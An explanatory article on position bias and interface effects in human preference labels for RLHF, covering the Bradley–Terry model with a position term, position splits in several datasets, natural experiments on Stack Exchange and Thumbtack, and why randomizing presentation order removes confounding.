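# How presentation order and the rating interface affect human preference labels, and what randomization can remove

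## What causes a preference label besides the two responses?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers, and sometimes how strongly. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels by giving each response a score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Anything that affects the labels can therefore affect how the finished system behaves.

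Raters, also called annotators, compare the responses on a screen. The presentation order is which response comes first, on the left or on top. A response's position can change its chance of winning. This is called a position effect, or often position bias. The rest of the screen is the interface, mainly the layout of the responses and the scale the rater uses to record the choice.

### One comparison, from prompt to score

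The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prints two answers to a question about how to sleep better. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other is many times longer, with headings, a numbered list of steps for tonight, bullet points for daily habits and a closing rule of thumb. Suppose a rater has to choose between the long answer, A, and the short one, B.

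The screen might look like the one in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a study in which 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with real answers from an online platform. It shows the question at the top, the two answers side by side below it in random order, and then the questions for the annotator. Annotators can scroll through an answer that is taller than its panel. The researchers hid vote counts, timestamps and authors' identities so that an answer's popularity on the platform could not influence the judgments.

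The rater reads or skims the responses, then clicks a rating. If there are only two buttons, that click is the label. Many interfaces have a finer scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training its reward model, and other developers have done the same.

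Preference datasets commonly store each comparison as a triplet of prompt, winning response and losing response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts its analysis from this triplet. The triplet does not record which response was on the left, how the page looked or what buttons it offered.

To get from triplets to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

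P(A preferred) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the long sleep answer has a score of 1.5 and the short one 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the long answer. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference.

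The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for each prompt and response. During training it scores both responses in a triplet, and the penalty is −log σ(score of winner − score of loser). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one. Training reduces the average penalty by pushing the scores of winners up and those of losers down, most strongly when the model's prediction was most wrong.

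Pukdee and colleagues worked out that minimising the penalty brings the model's predicted probabilities as close to the win rates for each pair of responses in the data as the Bradley–Terry formula allows. If the long answer wins 73 of 100 comparisons with the short one, training drives the gap between their scores towards ln(73/27), which is about 1. If something about the screen raises its wins to 80, the gap grows towards ln(80/20), about 1.4. The extra 0.4 goes into the scores of the two texts because the reward model receives only text.

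### The causes of the label as a graph

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim that one variable has no direct effect on the other. In the graph for the sleep comparison, the label comes last, and at least six arrows point to it.

The prompt affects the label directly because it determines what counts as a good answer. A numbered list suits a question about sleep but would be odd in a letter of condolence. The prompt also affects the label indirectly, through the responses a model wrote to it. Developers want to learn how the responses themselves affect the label. The label also depends on the rater, since two people can disagree about the same pair, and on the presentation order, layout and rating scale. All three of these can sway the rater's judgment, but the scale also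 determines which values the label can take.

Some of these arrows have better support than others. For the rater, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets. When they excluded annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also argue that labels partly reflect how the question was asked, citing some sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without having an opinion or built a preference on the spot from cues around them.

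The same rater may also judge differently from one hour to the next. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) add the rater's current state, meaning mood, attention and self-regulation, to the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model then learns from the average over all the states in which raters worked. Independent fluctuations around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a lasting shift in one direction remains however much data is collected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but report no measurements, so nobody yet knows whether strain or fatigue shifts preference labels this way. The same arithmetic applies to an interface that biases labels in one direction throughout a project.

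*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a rather different task that the interface affects preference labels. People compared trajectories, or stretches of behaviour, such as the route of a vehicle that is penalized for every move and earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One route may earn more points overall while another shows better decisions, so the preferred route depends on the rater's standard. The researchers tried to steer people towards a particular standard by displaying the relevant quantities on the screen, training people beforehand, or changing only the wording of the question. The display and the training brought choices close to that standard. The new wording also shifted choices, but significantly only for some standards in some settings.

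None of this changed what the trajectories contained or the points they earned, so the way of asking has its own effect. It is less clear how far this applies to text. Telling raters which standard to use is a stronger intervention than moving a panel, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they studied mostly coincide when raters judge single responses from a language model. They also say that people who collect text preferences usually assume either that the interface does not matter or that its designers have already made it good enough to elicit stable preferences.

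In the September 2026 edition, Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because the effects of subtle interface changes on how people interact with a model are not well studied. His open questions about preference data include how to measure the impact of a user interface in the data at all.

### Where published graphs put order and interface

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, drew a causal graph of how a preference label arises. The prompt leads to two responses, the rater assigns each an unobserved reward, and the two rewards determine the label through the Bradley–Terry formula. The graph has no node for order, layout or scale. In a footnote, they note that the two rewards could follow different distributions, for instance if raters systematically valued the response on the left more highly. They add that researchers commonly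 assume the same reward function for both responses, which rules this out.

Their notation could easily accommodate order. If the first response in the formula always means the one on the left, then A-left and B-left are separate treatments, each with its own label that a given person would produce. Layout is harder to fit in. Under their consistency assumption, a person has one potential label for each combination of prompt and responses, and the researcher observes that label. But if the same pair is shown in two layouts, a person may have two potential labels for one combination. The assumption then holds only if the description of what the person saw includes the layout.

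Other published graphs come from attempts to stop reward models from rewarding length or style for their own sake. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) has nodes for prompt and response features, length, and annotator bias and noise. *RRM* (2024) separates a signal that depends on the prompt from an artifact that depends on the responses alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the content of the prompt and response into factors that affect the true reward and spurious factors such as length. None of these graphs has a node for the screen, which is understandable in work that begins with a finished dataset. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, such a dataset typically contains the prompts, responses and labels, often includes timestamps, and does not reliably include rater identifiers.

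### Confounders, effect modifiers, randomization and estimands

A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose one model tends to write long answers, the collection script always puts its answers on the left, and raters choose the left answer slightly more often. Which model wrote an answer then affects both its length and, through its position, its chance of winning. Length and winning will correlate in the data even if no rater cares about length.

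The rater can also confound preference labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts, ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and also like detailed replies more than other people do. They tested a similar case with simulated raters on a well-known dataset of helpfulness prompts and harmlessness prompts, to which earlier researchers had added synthetic labels for the opposite objective. When each rater's objective fully matched the type of prompt, all three trained reward models scored just below 55% accuracy on mismatched examples, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose as the match loosened. Confounding only partly explains the low accuracy, because the fully matched training data also contained no mismatched examples to learn from.

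An **effect modifier** is a condition that changes how strongly another cause acts. For example, a short scrolling panel that hides the lower half of the long sleep answer may weaken the influence of its length, compared with a tall panel that shows the whole answer. In a causal graph, layout and responses each have an arrow into the label, whether or not the strength of one's effect depends on the other, so the graph doesn't show effect modification.

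**Randomization** means assigning a condition by chance, so that it is statistically independent of everything fixed beforehand. If the software tosses a fair coin before each comparison to decide whether A or B goes on the left, the result doesn't depend on A's length, the model that wrote A or the person about to read it. On the graph, the coin removes every arrow into presentation order but leaves the arrow from order to the label.

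Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that assigning prompts to raters at random removes confounding by breaking the link between who a rater is and what that rater reads. Raters with different objectives still respond differently to the same text.

An **estimand** is the quantity a study aims to estimate. For the two sleep answers, it could be the chance that a rater drawn at random from the pool prefers A to B, averaged equally over both orders, on a stated layout and scale. If 78% of raters choose A when it is on the left and 68% when it is on the right, this estimand is 73%. A collector who showed A only on the left would get 78%, which is the correct value for a different estimand, the chance that a rater prefers A when it is on the left.

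Published definitions of the preference being estimated differ in how much they specify about presentation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) defines its target as the probability that a randomly sampled evaluator prefers one model's response "under the given evaluation protocol", and it discards ties. This makes the interface part of the definition, so changing the layout may change the quantity being estimated. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines its target as the probability that a model's ranking of two responses agrees with a reference preference, over a specified distribution of pairs. It doesn't specify how people saw those pairs. Pukdee and colleagues define their target on an unordered pair, in which neither response comes first. This is sensible for a reward model, which will later score responses that have no left or right,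 but the raters who supplied the data always saw the responses in some order.

### What the collector can set

Of the causes on the graph, the collector directly sets presentation order, layout and rating scale. These are software settings, so the collector can randomize them without changing either response. Length and formatting are part of the responses. Shortening the long sleep answer to match the short one would mean cutting the advice about morning light and wake times, and a rater who then switched preference might be reacting to the missing advice rather than the length.

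This makes the influence of length hard to isolate once the labels are collected. If 80% of winning responses are longer, as in an example from *RRM*, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer response, and the labels alone may not show whether raters wanted length or something that tends to come with it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would like researchers to generate pairs that differ in a single property, but they acknowledge that this requires much finer control over what a language model writes.

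The graph gives some reason to doubt that random assignment deals with layout and scale as well as it deals with order, although the collector sets all three. A layout that makes raters weigh length more heavily does so in every comparison that uses it, even if the collector chose it at random.

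## How much does a response's position change what people choose?

If a dataset records which response came first, we can check for an effect of presentation order by counting how often each position won. Nvidia published this count for a dataset it built to train reward models. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, and Response 2 won somewhat more often (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

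### One gap with two explanations

Scale AI, Nvidia's data-labelling contractor, gave each pair to three to five independent annotators. The annotators first rated each response on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Then they chose the better response and marked how much better it was, with no option to call a tie. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three choices that were closest together and rounded the result. They dropped the tenth of pairs on which even those three choices differed widely. In about 22% of the remaining pairs, the average rounded to zero, so neither response won.

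Response 2 won 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%. Among the 7,118 decided pairs, Response 2's share is 41.6 / (41.6 + 36.5), or 53.3%. If both positions were equally likely to win, that share would rarely exceed 51.2% by chance.

Most of the gap came from slight preferences. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%, so Response 2 received 55.6% of the slight preferences, compared with 51.6% of the stronger ones.

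The researchers offer two possible reasons. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often than Response 1, or annotators may have a recency bias, meaning the response they read later makes a stronger impression on them.

The counts fit either explanation. Suppose position has no effect and a stronger model beats a weaker one 65% of the time. If the stronger model wrote Response 2 in 61% of pairs, Response 2 would win 0.61 × 65% + 0.39 × 35%, or 53.3%. A modest imbalance in which model wrote which response could therefore produce the whole gap. It could also hide a position effect in the other direction. If the stronger models mostly wrote Response 2 and annotators favored the response they read first, the true position effect would have the opposite sign to the gap.

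The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured Response 2, which was rated higher in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. These ratings don't settle whether Response 2 was simply better. Annotators rated each response separately but had both in front of them, so if the later one made a stronger impression, it could have earned a higher rating as well as more wins. The ratings and the choices also had a correlation of 0.90, so the ratings are hardly independent evidence.

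The concentration in slight verdicts weakly suggests a position effect, since a small effect would mostly change the outcome of close comparisons. However, a small difference in quality would also produce many slight verdicts, and an overall verdict of "slightly better" can come from averaging annotators who disagreed. Better evidence would come from showing the same pairs in both orders, or from comparing each model's win rate as Response 1 with its win rate as Response 2.

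Nvidia's next dataset used nearly the same procedure on more than four times as many pairs. On a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average verdict of +0.065 for the older dataset and −0.003, effectively zero, for the new one.

The overall average is near zero, but the effect differs by type of task. The averages were +0.030 for general prompts, +0.023 for science and mathematics, +0.042 for prompts in languages other than English, and −0.128 for code. The code average shows a preference for Response 1 and is twice as large in magnitude as the average in the older dataset. It is about six standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

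The researchers call the position bias low because these averages are small next to the standard deviation of almost 2. But the standard deviation measures how much verdicts vary from pair to pair. It doesn't show whether a small average bias is real, or whether biases in opposite directions have cancelled out.

Scale AI supplied the annotators for both general prompts and code, although the code annotators needed software engineering experience. Either the position effect depends on the kind of task, or some subsets had more of the stronger models in one position. The researchers again mention uneven sampling of models and annotator bias as possible causes. Uneven sampling could matter a good deal, since the 17 models ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters.

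### The same pair in both orders

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test that controls for who wrote each response, reported in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They recruited 75 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into 25 groups of three. They gave each group one question, a reference answer and 15 pairs of answers from language models.

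Every worker judged all 15 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner each time, for 30 comparisons per worker and 2,250 in total. The instructions told workers to click a button to open System A's answer, then another to open System B's, so they read the answers in the order shown on the screen.

Koo and colleagues counted a pair as showing order bias if the worker chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different text each time. A worker choosing at random would pick the first answer twice in a quarter of pairs and the last answer twice in another quarter. The figure for people was 0.20, which is below that baseline, so it doesn't show by itself that position influenced anyone.

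A little algebra gives the largest position effect that the figure allows. Let f be the share of pairs in which workers chose the first answer both times, and l the share in which they chose the last answer both times. In all the other pairs they stayed with the same text, which gives each position one win. The first position therefore wins this share of all comparisons:

f + (1 − f − l) / 2 = 1/2 + (f − l) / 2

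Only the difference between f and l reveals a position effect. The results table gives a single order figure for people and describes it as the worst performance, which suggests it is the larger of f and l. If f is 0.20 and l is zero, the first position wins 60% of comparisons. If both are 0.20, each position wins half, and the workers were merely inconsistent. The effect could equally favor the last position. The experiment is therefore compatible with any effect from zero to ten percentage points in either direction, and a position effect like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference is well within that range.

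The design may also hide part of the effect, because each worker saw the same pair twice within 30 comparisons and could repeat a choice they remembered. Agreement among the workers was low, at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (rankings with nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings), so many of their choices may have been noise.

### Votes by side in arenas

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare language models, and it collects far more votes than a paid study can. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. If the platform also assigns the models to sides at random, neither side gets better answers on average, and any lasting gap in votes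 between the sides is a position effect.

*DIAL* (2026), which is mainly about automated judges, lists the human labels in a sample of 7,738 Chatbot Arena records: 2,771 votes for a, 2,659 for b, 814 ties and 1,494 votes for "both bad". Response a won 51.0% of the decided votes, with a margin of error of about ±1.3 points. That range includes both an even split and a two-point tilt towards a.

This reading assumes that a and b still stand for the two sides of the screen. Researchers often reshuffle the letters when they prepare a dataset. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) merged three sets of human preferences, one of them from the arena, and assigned the letters A and B at random. People in the merged data chose B almost exactly half the time, but the reshuffling would have produced that result even if every visitor had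 chosen the response on the left.

A larger sample could detect a much smaller effect. The public release that *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses contains 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. If about 70% of them have a winner, as in the smaller sample, counting wins by side would measure the left side's share of wins to within about a third of a percentage point.

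A newer arena with paid annotators shows a clearer gap. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained annotators to compare short role-play replies from 15 language models. Of 17,676 votes, 43.63% went to B and 39.23% to A. In the rest, annotators judged both replies good or both poor. B received 52.7% of the decided votes, which the researchers describe as a mild position effect.

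At least three annotators judged each pair, so the votes are not fully independent, but the gap is too large to be due to chance even after a generous allowance for this. The gap apparently persisted although annotators had to justify every preference in writing. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, we can attribute the gap to position only if strong and weak models appeared equally often as A and as B.

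| Data | Decided judgments | Share for first or A | Share for second or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 7,118 pairs | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| *Social Arena* | about 14,600 votes | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Chatbot Arena sample in *DIAL* | 5,430 votes | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| MT-Bench sample in *DIAL* | 842 labels | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| PandaLM sample in *DIAL* | 842 labels | 47.3% | 52.7% |

The splits in MT-Bench and PandaLM, two smaller collections of human judgments, are within the range of chance. Neither position leads by more than seven percentage points in any of the five sets. However, raw splits like these can be a poor guide to how position affects people's choices.

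### What chance ordering revealed in ranked lists

Two studies compared ordinary data from ranked lists with data from lists in randomized order, and the ordinary data was misleading in a different way in each. The first looked at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. Until August 2009, the sites listed answers with the same score from oldest to newest. They then switched to listing them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) used this switch as a natural experiment in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*.

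The votes came from Stack Overflow, the largest Stack Exchange site, with about 200,000 from before the switch in how tied answers were ordered and 2.8 million from after it. The analysis covered cases in which exactly two answers had the same score and measured how often the vote went to the older one. The older answer always came first before the switch, but only half the time afterwards.

The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, it won about 45% of the time when always listed first and about 35% of the time under random order. The 35% averages the cases where it came first and the cases where it came second, so it must have won about 25% of the time in second place. Moving the same answer from second place to first so nearly doubled its chance of winning.

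The advantage of the top position didn't show in the older records because the old rule always put the newer answer second, and voters on pages with many answers preferred newer answers. The top answer won 45% of the votes in those records, which alone would have suggested that the top position was a slight handicap. Only the random order separated the effect of position from the effect of age.

The comparison spans several years, in which the site may have changed in other ways, but Burghardt and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they looked at the six months on either side of the switch. An earlier study of the same event pooled all the data and found no significant position effect. Burghardt and colleagues split the votes by the number of answers on the page and found that the top position's advantage grew as the number of answers increased.

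They also ran a randomized experiment on Mechanical Turk, in which workers chose the best answer to each of ten questions from an English-learning forum, with either two or eight answers per question. In one version, 270 workers saw the answers in random order without scores. With eight answers, the workers favoured those near the top. With two, they chose the last more often than the first (p < 0.000001), which the researchers say needs further work to explain. Of their results, the two-answer one is the closest to a preference label, and it agrees in direction with *HelpSteer2-Preference* and *Social Arena*.

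In the other version, 228 workers saw a score beside each answer and believed that it counted earlier votes. The scores were random, and the page listed the answers from the highest score to the lowest. The first of two answers now won 58% of the time. Showing the random scores had reversed the direction of the position bias, although the answers were the same.

The second study comes from Thumbtack, an online marketplace where customers look for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. In *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, Demsyn-Jones (2022) set out to measure how much appearing near the top of the search results raises the chance that a customer contacts a professional. Estimates from the ordinary logs are too high because the ranking system tries to put the best matches at the top.

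Thumbtack therefore set aside half of its traffic and, in most of those searches, swapped two professionals at random. Ten of the eleven possible swaps were between neighbours. Thumbtack then calculated the contact rate for each position by averaging the professionals whom the system had placed there with those whom the swap had moved there. Both positions in a swap held the same mix of people, so the difference between their averages came from position alone.

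Suppose, as an invented example, that customers contact top-ranked professionals in 10% of searches when they appear first and in 6% when they appear second. For second-ranked professionals, the rates are 8% and 4.8%. In the ordinary log, the comparison is between 10% and 4.8%, which suggests that appearing first multiplies the contact rate by about 2.1. With the swaps, it is between 10% + 8% and 6% + 4.8%, which gives 1.67, the same ratio as within each group.

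At Thumbtack, the randomized estimates still showed a large advantage for the first few positions, but a much smaller one than the company's earlier estimates from ordinary data. The share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower in the traffic with randomized swaps, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual level. When the company rebuilt its ranking model with the new estimates, contacts rose by 1.6%, but the new model also included other changes.

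The effect sizes in these two studies don't apply to preference labels, because a customer with 30 plumbers to choose from can ignore most of them, whereas a paid rater is told to compare just two responses. But preference data can have the same errors as the ordinary records in these studies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has the error found in the Thumbtack records if stronger models wrote Response 2 more often, and the error found in the Stack Exchange records if they wrote Response 1 more often.

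### Why position might matter

Psychologists call a preference for whatever comes first a primacy effect. Burghardt and colleagues think it helps explain the choices among eight answers, since nearly all their workers scrolled from top to bottom and so saw the top answers first. A primacy effect can't explain why the second of two answers won.

Recency would instead favor the second response, because a rater who has just finished it remembers it better and may give it more credit. This advantage should grow when the responses are long and when the rater can't easily look back. The direction fits the results for two answers on Mechanical Turk and the gaps in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and *Social Arena*. The code pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* fit less well, because annotators leaned towards Response 1 even though these responses were the longest in the dataset, at 2,101 characters on average.

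Raters may also stop early. Search engine research describes this behavior with the cascade model, in which a reader goes down a list and stops at the first satisfactory result. Demsyn-Jones shows that Thumbtack customers don't follow this model exactly. Some contacted several professionals, and among those who contacted exactly two, about 30% contacted the lower-ranked one first. Others stopped scrolling without contacting anyone.

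A hurried rater comparing two responses might read the first, find it good enough and barely look at the second. This would favour the first response, especially when both are long and in the judgments that raters finish fastest. A collector who records the time per comparison could check for this effect.

Readers may assume that whoever arranged the page put the best item first. This probably explains part of what happened when Burghardt and colleagues added scores. It predicts an advantage for the first response that shrinks when raters know the order is random. Position may also affect choices through attention. Workers tended to choose answers on which their mouse had spent more time, but without scores they moved the mouse over all positions about equally, so attention could explain little of the position effect in that version.

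Habit and ease of clicking can affect choices independently of reading. A tired rater may keep pressing the nearest button, or the one they pressed in the previous comparison. Such a rater should favour the same button whatever the responses contain, and if the designer moves that button without moving the texts, the preference should move with it. Raters may have different habits, so their biases could cancel out on average but still add noise to the labels.

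The mechanisms also differ in how the effect of position should vary with the quality gap between the responses. A rater who clicks without reading will follow position just as often when one response is clearly better. If position instead adds a fixed amount to the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores, it changes choices most when the responses are equally good. An amount that raises a 50% chance to 53.3% would raise an 88% chance only to a little over 89%. This fits the HelpSteer2-Preference gap, which is concentrated in slight preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports the same pattern in language-model judges, which can be far more affected by position than people are. Their bias almost disappeared when the two models being compared differed a lot in performance.

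If people follow the same pattern, the size of the position effect depends on which responses they compare. It should be larger for two versions of the same model than for a strong model and a weak one, even with the same raters and interface.

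## Why does random order stop position from misleading the reward model?

A reward model scores one response at a time, and its input doesn't include where the response appeared on the screen. Position can therefore distort the scores only if it correlates with some feature of the text. Deciding the order by a fair coin flip removes any such correlation. Adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry model lets us calculate how much error the coin flip prevents and how much remains.

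### Adding position to the Bradley–Terry model

Davidson and Beaver proposed this extension in 1977. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) illustrates it with taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because they tried it first, and with sport, where the home team usually has an advantage. In the original model, each item has a strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The extension multiplies the strength of the item in the favored position by a constant, γ. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A wins with probability γa / (γa + b) in the favored position and a / (a + γb) in the other.

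A score is the logarithm of a strength. Write Δ for the score of A minus the score of B, and δ for the logarithm of γ:

P(A preferred) = σ(Δ + δ) when A is in the favored position

P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − δ) when B is in the favored position

So position adds or subtracts a fixed amount, in the same units as the scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives a realistic size for this amount. Response 2 won 53.3% of the decided pairs, and if position caused the whole gap, δ would be ln(41.6 / 36.5), or about 0.13.

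### What the reward model learns from a fixed order

Suppose two language models, X and Y, write equally good responses, and the collection script always puts X's response in the favored position. Δ is zero, so X wins a fraction σ(0.13) of comparisons, or about 53%. Training then pushes the average score of X's responses about 0.13 above that of Y's.

The reward model has to attach this 0.13 to something in the text. If X uses more headings than Y, or tends to close with an offer of further help, the reward model will score those features higher. Training a language model on these scores will then encourage headings even though raters didn't ask for them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the estimate converges on 0.13 instead of zero.

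A fixed order can also reverse a real preference. If X's responses are slightly worse, with Δ = −0.1, but X always has the favored position, it still wins 50.7% of comparisons, because σ(−0.1 + 0.13) = σ(0.03) ≈ 0.507. A partial imbalance creates a proportionally smaller false gap. If X has the favored position in 60% of comparisons, the gap is about (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.13 = 0.026.

Balancing presentation order only across the whole dataset doesn't stop position from misleading the reward model. For example, a script could put the longer response first on general questions and second on coding questions, with equal numbers of each. The longer response would come first half the time overall. But the reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn from position-biased labels to favor longer responses on one kind of question and shorter responses on the other.

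Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *OSCAR*. They study language models as judges, but their mathematics applies equally to people. When the fit omits position and the order is unbalanced, the scores shift roughly in proportion to δ. When every comparison is equally likely to appear in either order, that error vanishes, leaving one roughly proportional to δ². For δ = 0.13, the first error can reach 0.13, while the second stays below 0.01.

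### What the coin changes in the causal graph

If the script always puts model X's response in the same position, the identity of the model is a confounder, because it determines the position and can also affect which response the rater prefers. Choosing the order by coin flip stops the model from influencing position, along with any other cause, including those nobody has thought of. A collector who instead tries to correct for a fixed order afterwards has to know what determined the order and have a record of it.

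Position still sways raters when the order is random. On evenly matched pairs, it changes about one label in 30. But those changes favor X and Y equally often, so for the reward model they are noise that averages out as labels accumulate.

The causal framework of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar makes this precise. Once order is part of the treatment, each rater has one potential label for each order, and the researcher observes only one of the two. To learn the average of each from observed data, two of their conditions matter here:

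- The assignment must be independent of the potential labels, a condition called unconfoundedness.
- Every assignment must have some chance of occurring, which they call positivity.

A fixed order violates the second condition. If raters never see X in the less favored position, those comparisons alone can't establish how X would have done there. Choosing the order with a fair coin flip guarantees both conditions.

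The order has to be randomized before the rater sees the responses. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia did something similar at a later stage, when they trained one type of reward model to read both responses in a *HelpSteer2-Preference* pair together. They added copies of the pairs to the training set with the responses swapped and the labels changed to match. This discourages the model from favoring a position, but it can't undo an effect on the annotators, because each copy keeps the verdict they reached with the original order. If a stronger model had mostly written Response 2, its text would have the same surplus of wins in the original pairs and the swapped copies.

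### An early use in search engines

Researchers were randomizing order to learn from choices before there were preference labels for language models. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, wanted to train a search engine on its users' clicks, which depend heavily on rank. They describe a study in which volunteers searched with Google and expert judges rated the results. When the judges thought the second result was more relevant, volunteers who saw Google's normal ranking still clicked the top result 7 times in 20 and the second 4 times in 20.

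Earlier work had tried to correct for this without changing the page, by treating a click as a preference for that result over those the user had skipped above it. These preferences always favor a lower result over a higher one, so a system could satisfy all of them by reversing its ranking.

Radlinski and Joachims instead grouped neighboring results into pairs and swapped each pair with probability one half. They counted only clicks on the lower result. If users click document A when it is below B more often than they click B when it is below A, the method infers that A is more relevant. Both counts come from the lower position, so position affects them alike.

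They proved that this picks out the more relevant document under two assumptions. Clicks must depend on how relevant the documents are, not on which documents they are. Making a document more relevant must also raise its own clicks more than it raises clicks on the document below. They checked the second assumption on a search engine for the arXiv collection of academic articles, recording 44,399 queries over about three months. They often moved the fiftieth result into the top eight to get a result that was probably less relevant. A poor result above changed how often people clicked the one below, but much less than a change in the lower result itself did.

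The theorem settles which document is more relevant and leaves open by how much. Random order gives preference labels much the same guarantee.

### Why the fitted gap is slightly too small

When a fair coin decides the order, A's expected win rate is the average of its rates in the two positions:

m(Δ) = ½ [σ(Δ + δ) + σ(Δ − δ)]

If the two responses are equally good, Δ is zero and the two terms add up to 1, so A wins half the time. The average rises with Δ, so the better response wins more than half the time. Random order therefore preserves the sign of Δ for every pair.

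Random order doesn't quite preserve the size of the score difference. If Δ = 1, A would win 73.1% of comparisons without a position effect. With δ = 0.13, A wins 75.6% in the favored position and 70.5% in the other, so its average win rate m is 73.0% and the fitted score difference is ln(m / (1 − m)) = 0.996. With δ = 1, the two rates are 88.1% and 50%, the average is 69.0%, and the fitted difference is only 0.80.

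The cause is the shape of σ, which flattens as it approaches 1. A gains less from the good position than it loses from the bad one. For small δ, the size of the loss follows from the standard approximation of a curve by its slope σ′ and its curvature σ″:

σ(Δ + δ) ≈ σ(Δ) + δσ′(Δ) + (δ²/2)σ″(Δ)

σ(Δ − δ) ≈ σ(Δ) − δσ′(Δ) + (δ²/2)σ″(Δ)

In the average, the two terms in δ cancel, which leaves

m(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ) + (δ²/2)σ″(Δ)

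Random order cancels the terms that favour one position. The remaining error depends on the curvature, σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is zero when the responses are equally good and negative when A is better. At Δ = 1 the curvature is −0.091, and multiplying it by 0.13²/2 gives −0.0008, which is the drop from 73.1% to 73.0%. Because the error is proportional to δ², halving the position effect reduces it to a quarter.

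| δ | Favored position's share between equal responses | Win rate averaged over both orders when Δ = 1 | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.13 | 53.3% | 73.0% | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

The human data in the previous section fall near the top of this table, and some language-model judges fall near the bottom. Liu and colleagues found one judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments when it saw the same pairs in both orders. They also calculated that the fitted difference between nearly equal responses shrinks to 1 − D² of its true size, where D is the favored position's share of wins minus the other position's share when the responses are equally good. With shares of 53.3% and 46.7%, D is about 0.065 and the fitted difference shrinks by 0.4%. A judge that picks the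 first of two equal responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its fitted differences shrink to 36% of their true size.

They tested the formula on judgments by real models. In one dataset, the judgments of one model, Llama-4-Scout, were 54% as responsive to quality when averaged over both orders as when corrected for position. The median over 15 judges was 93%.

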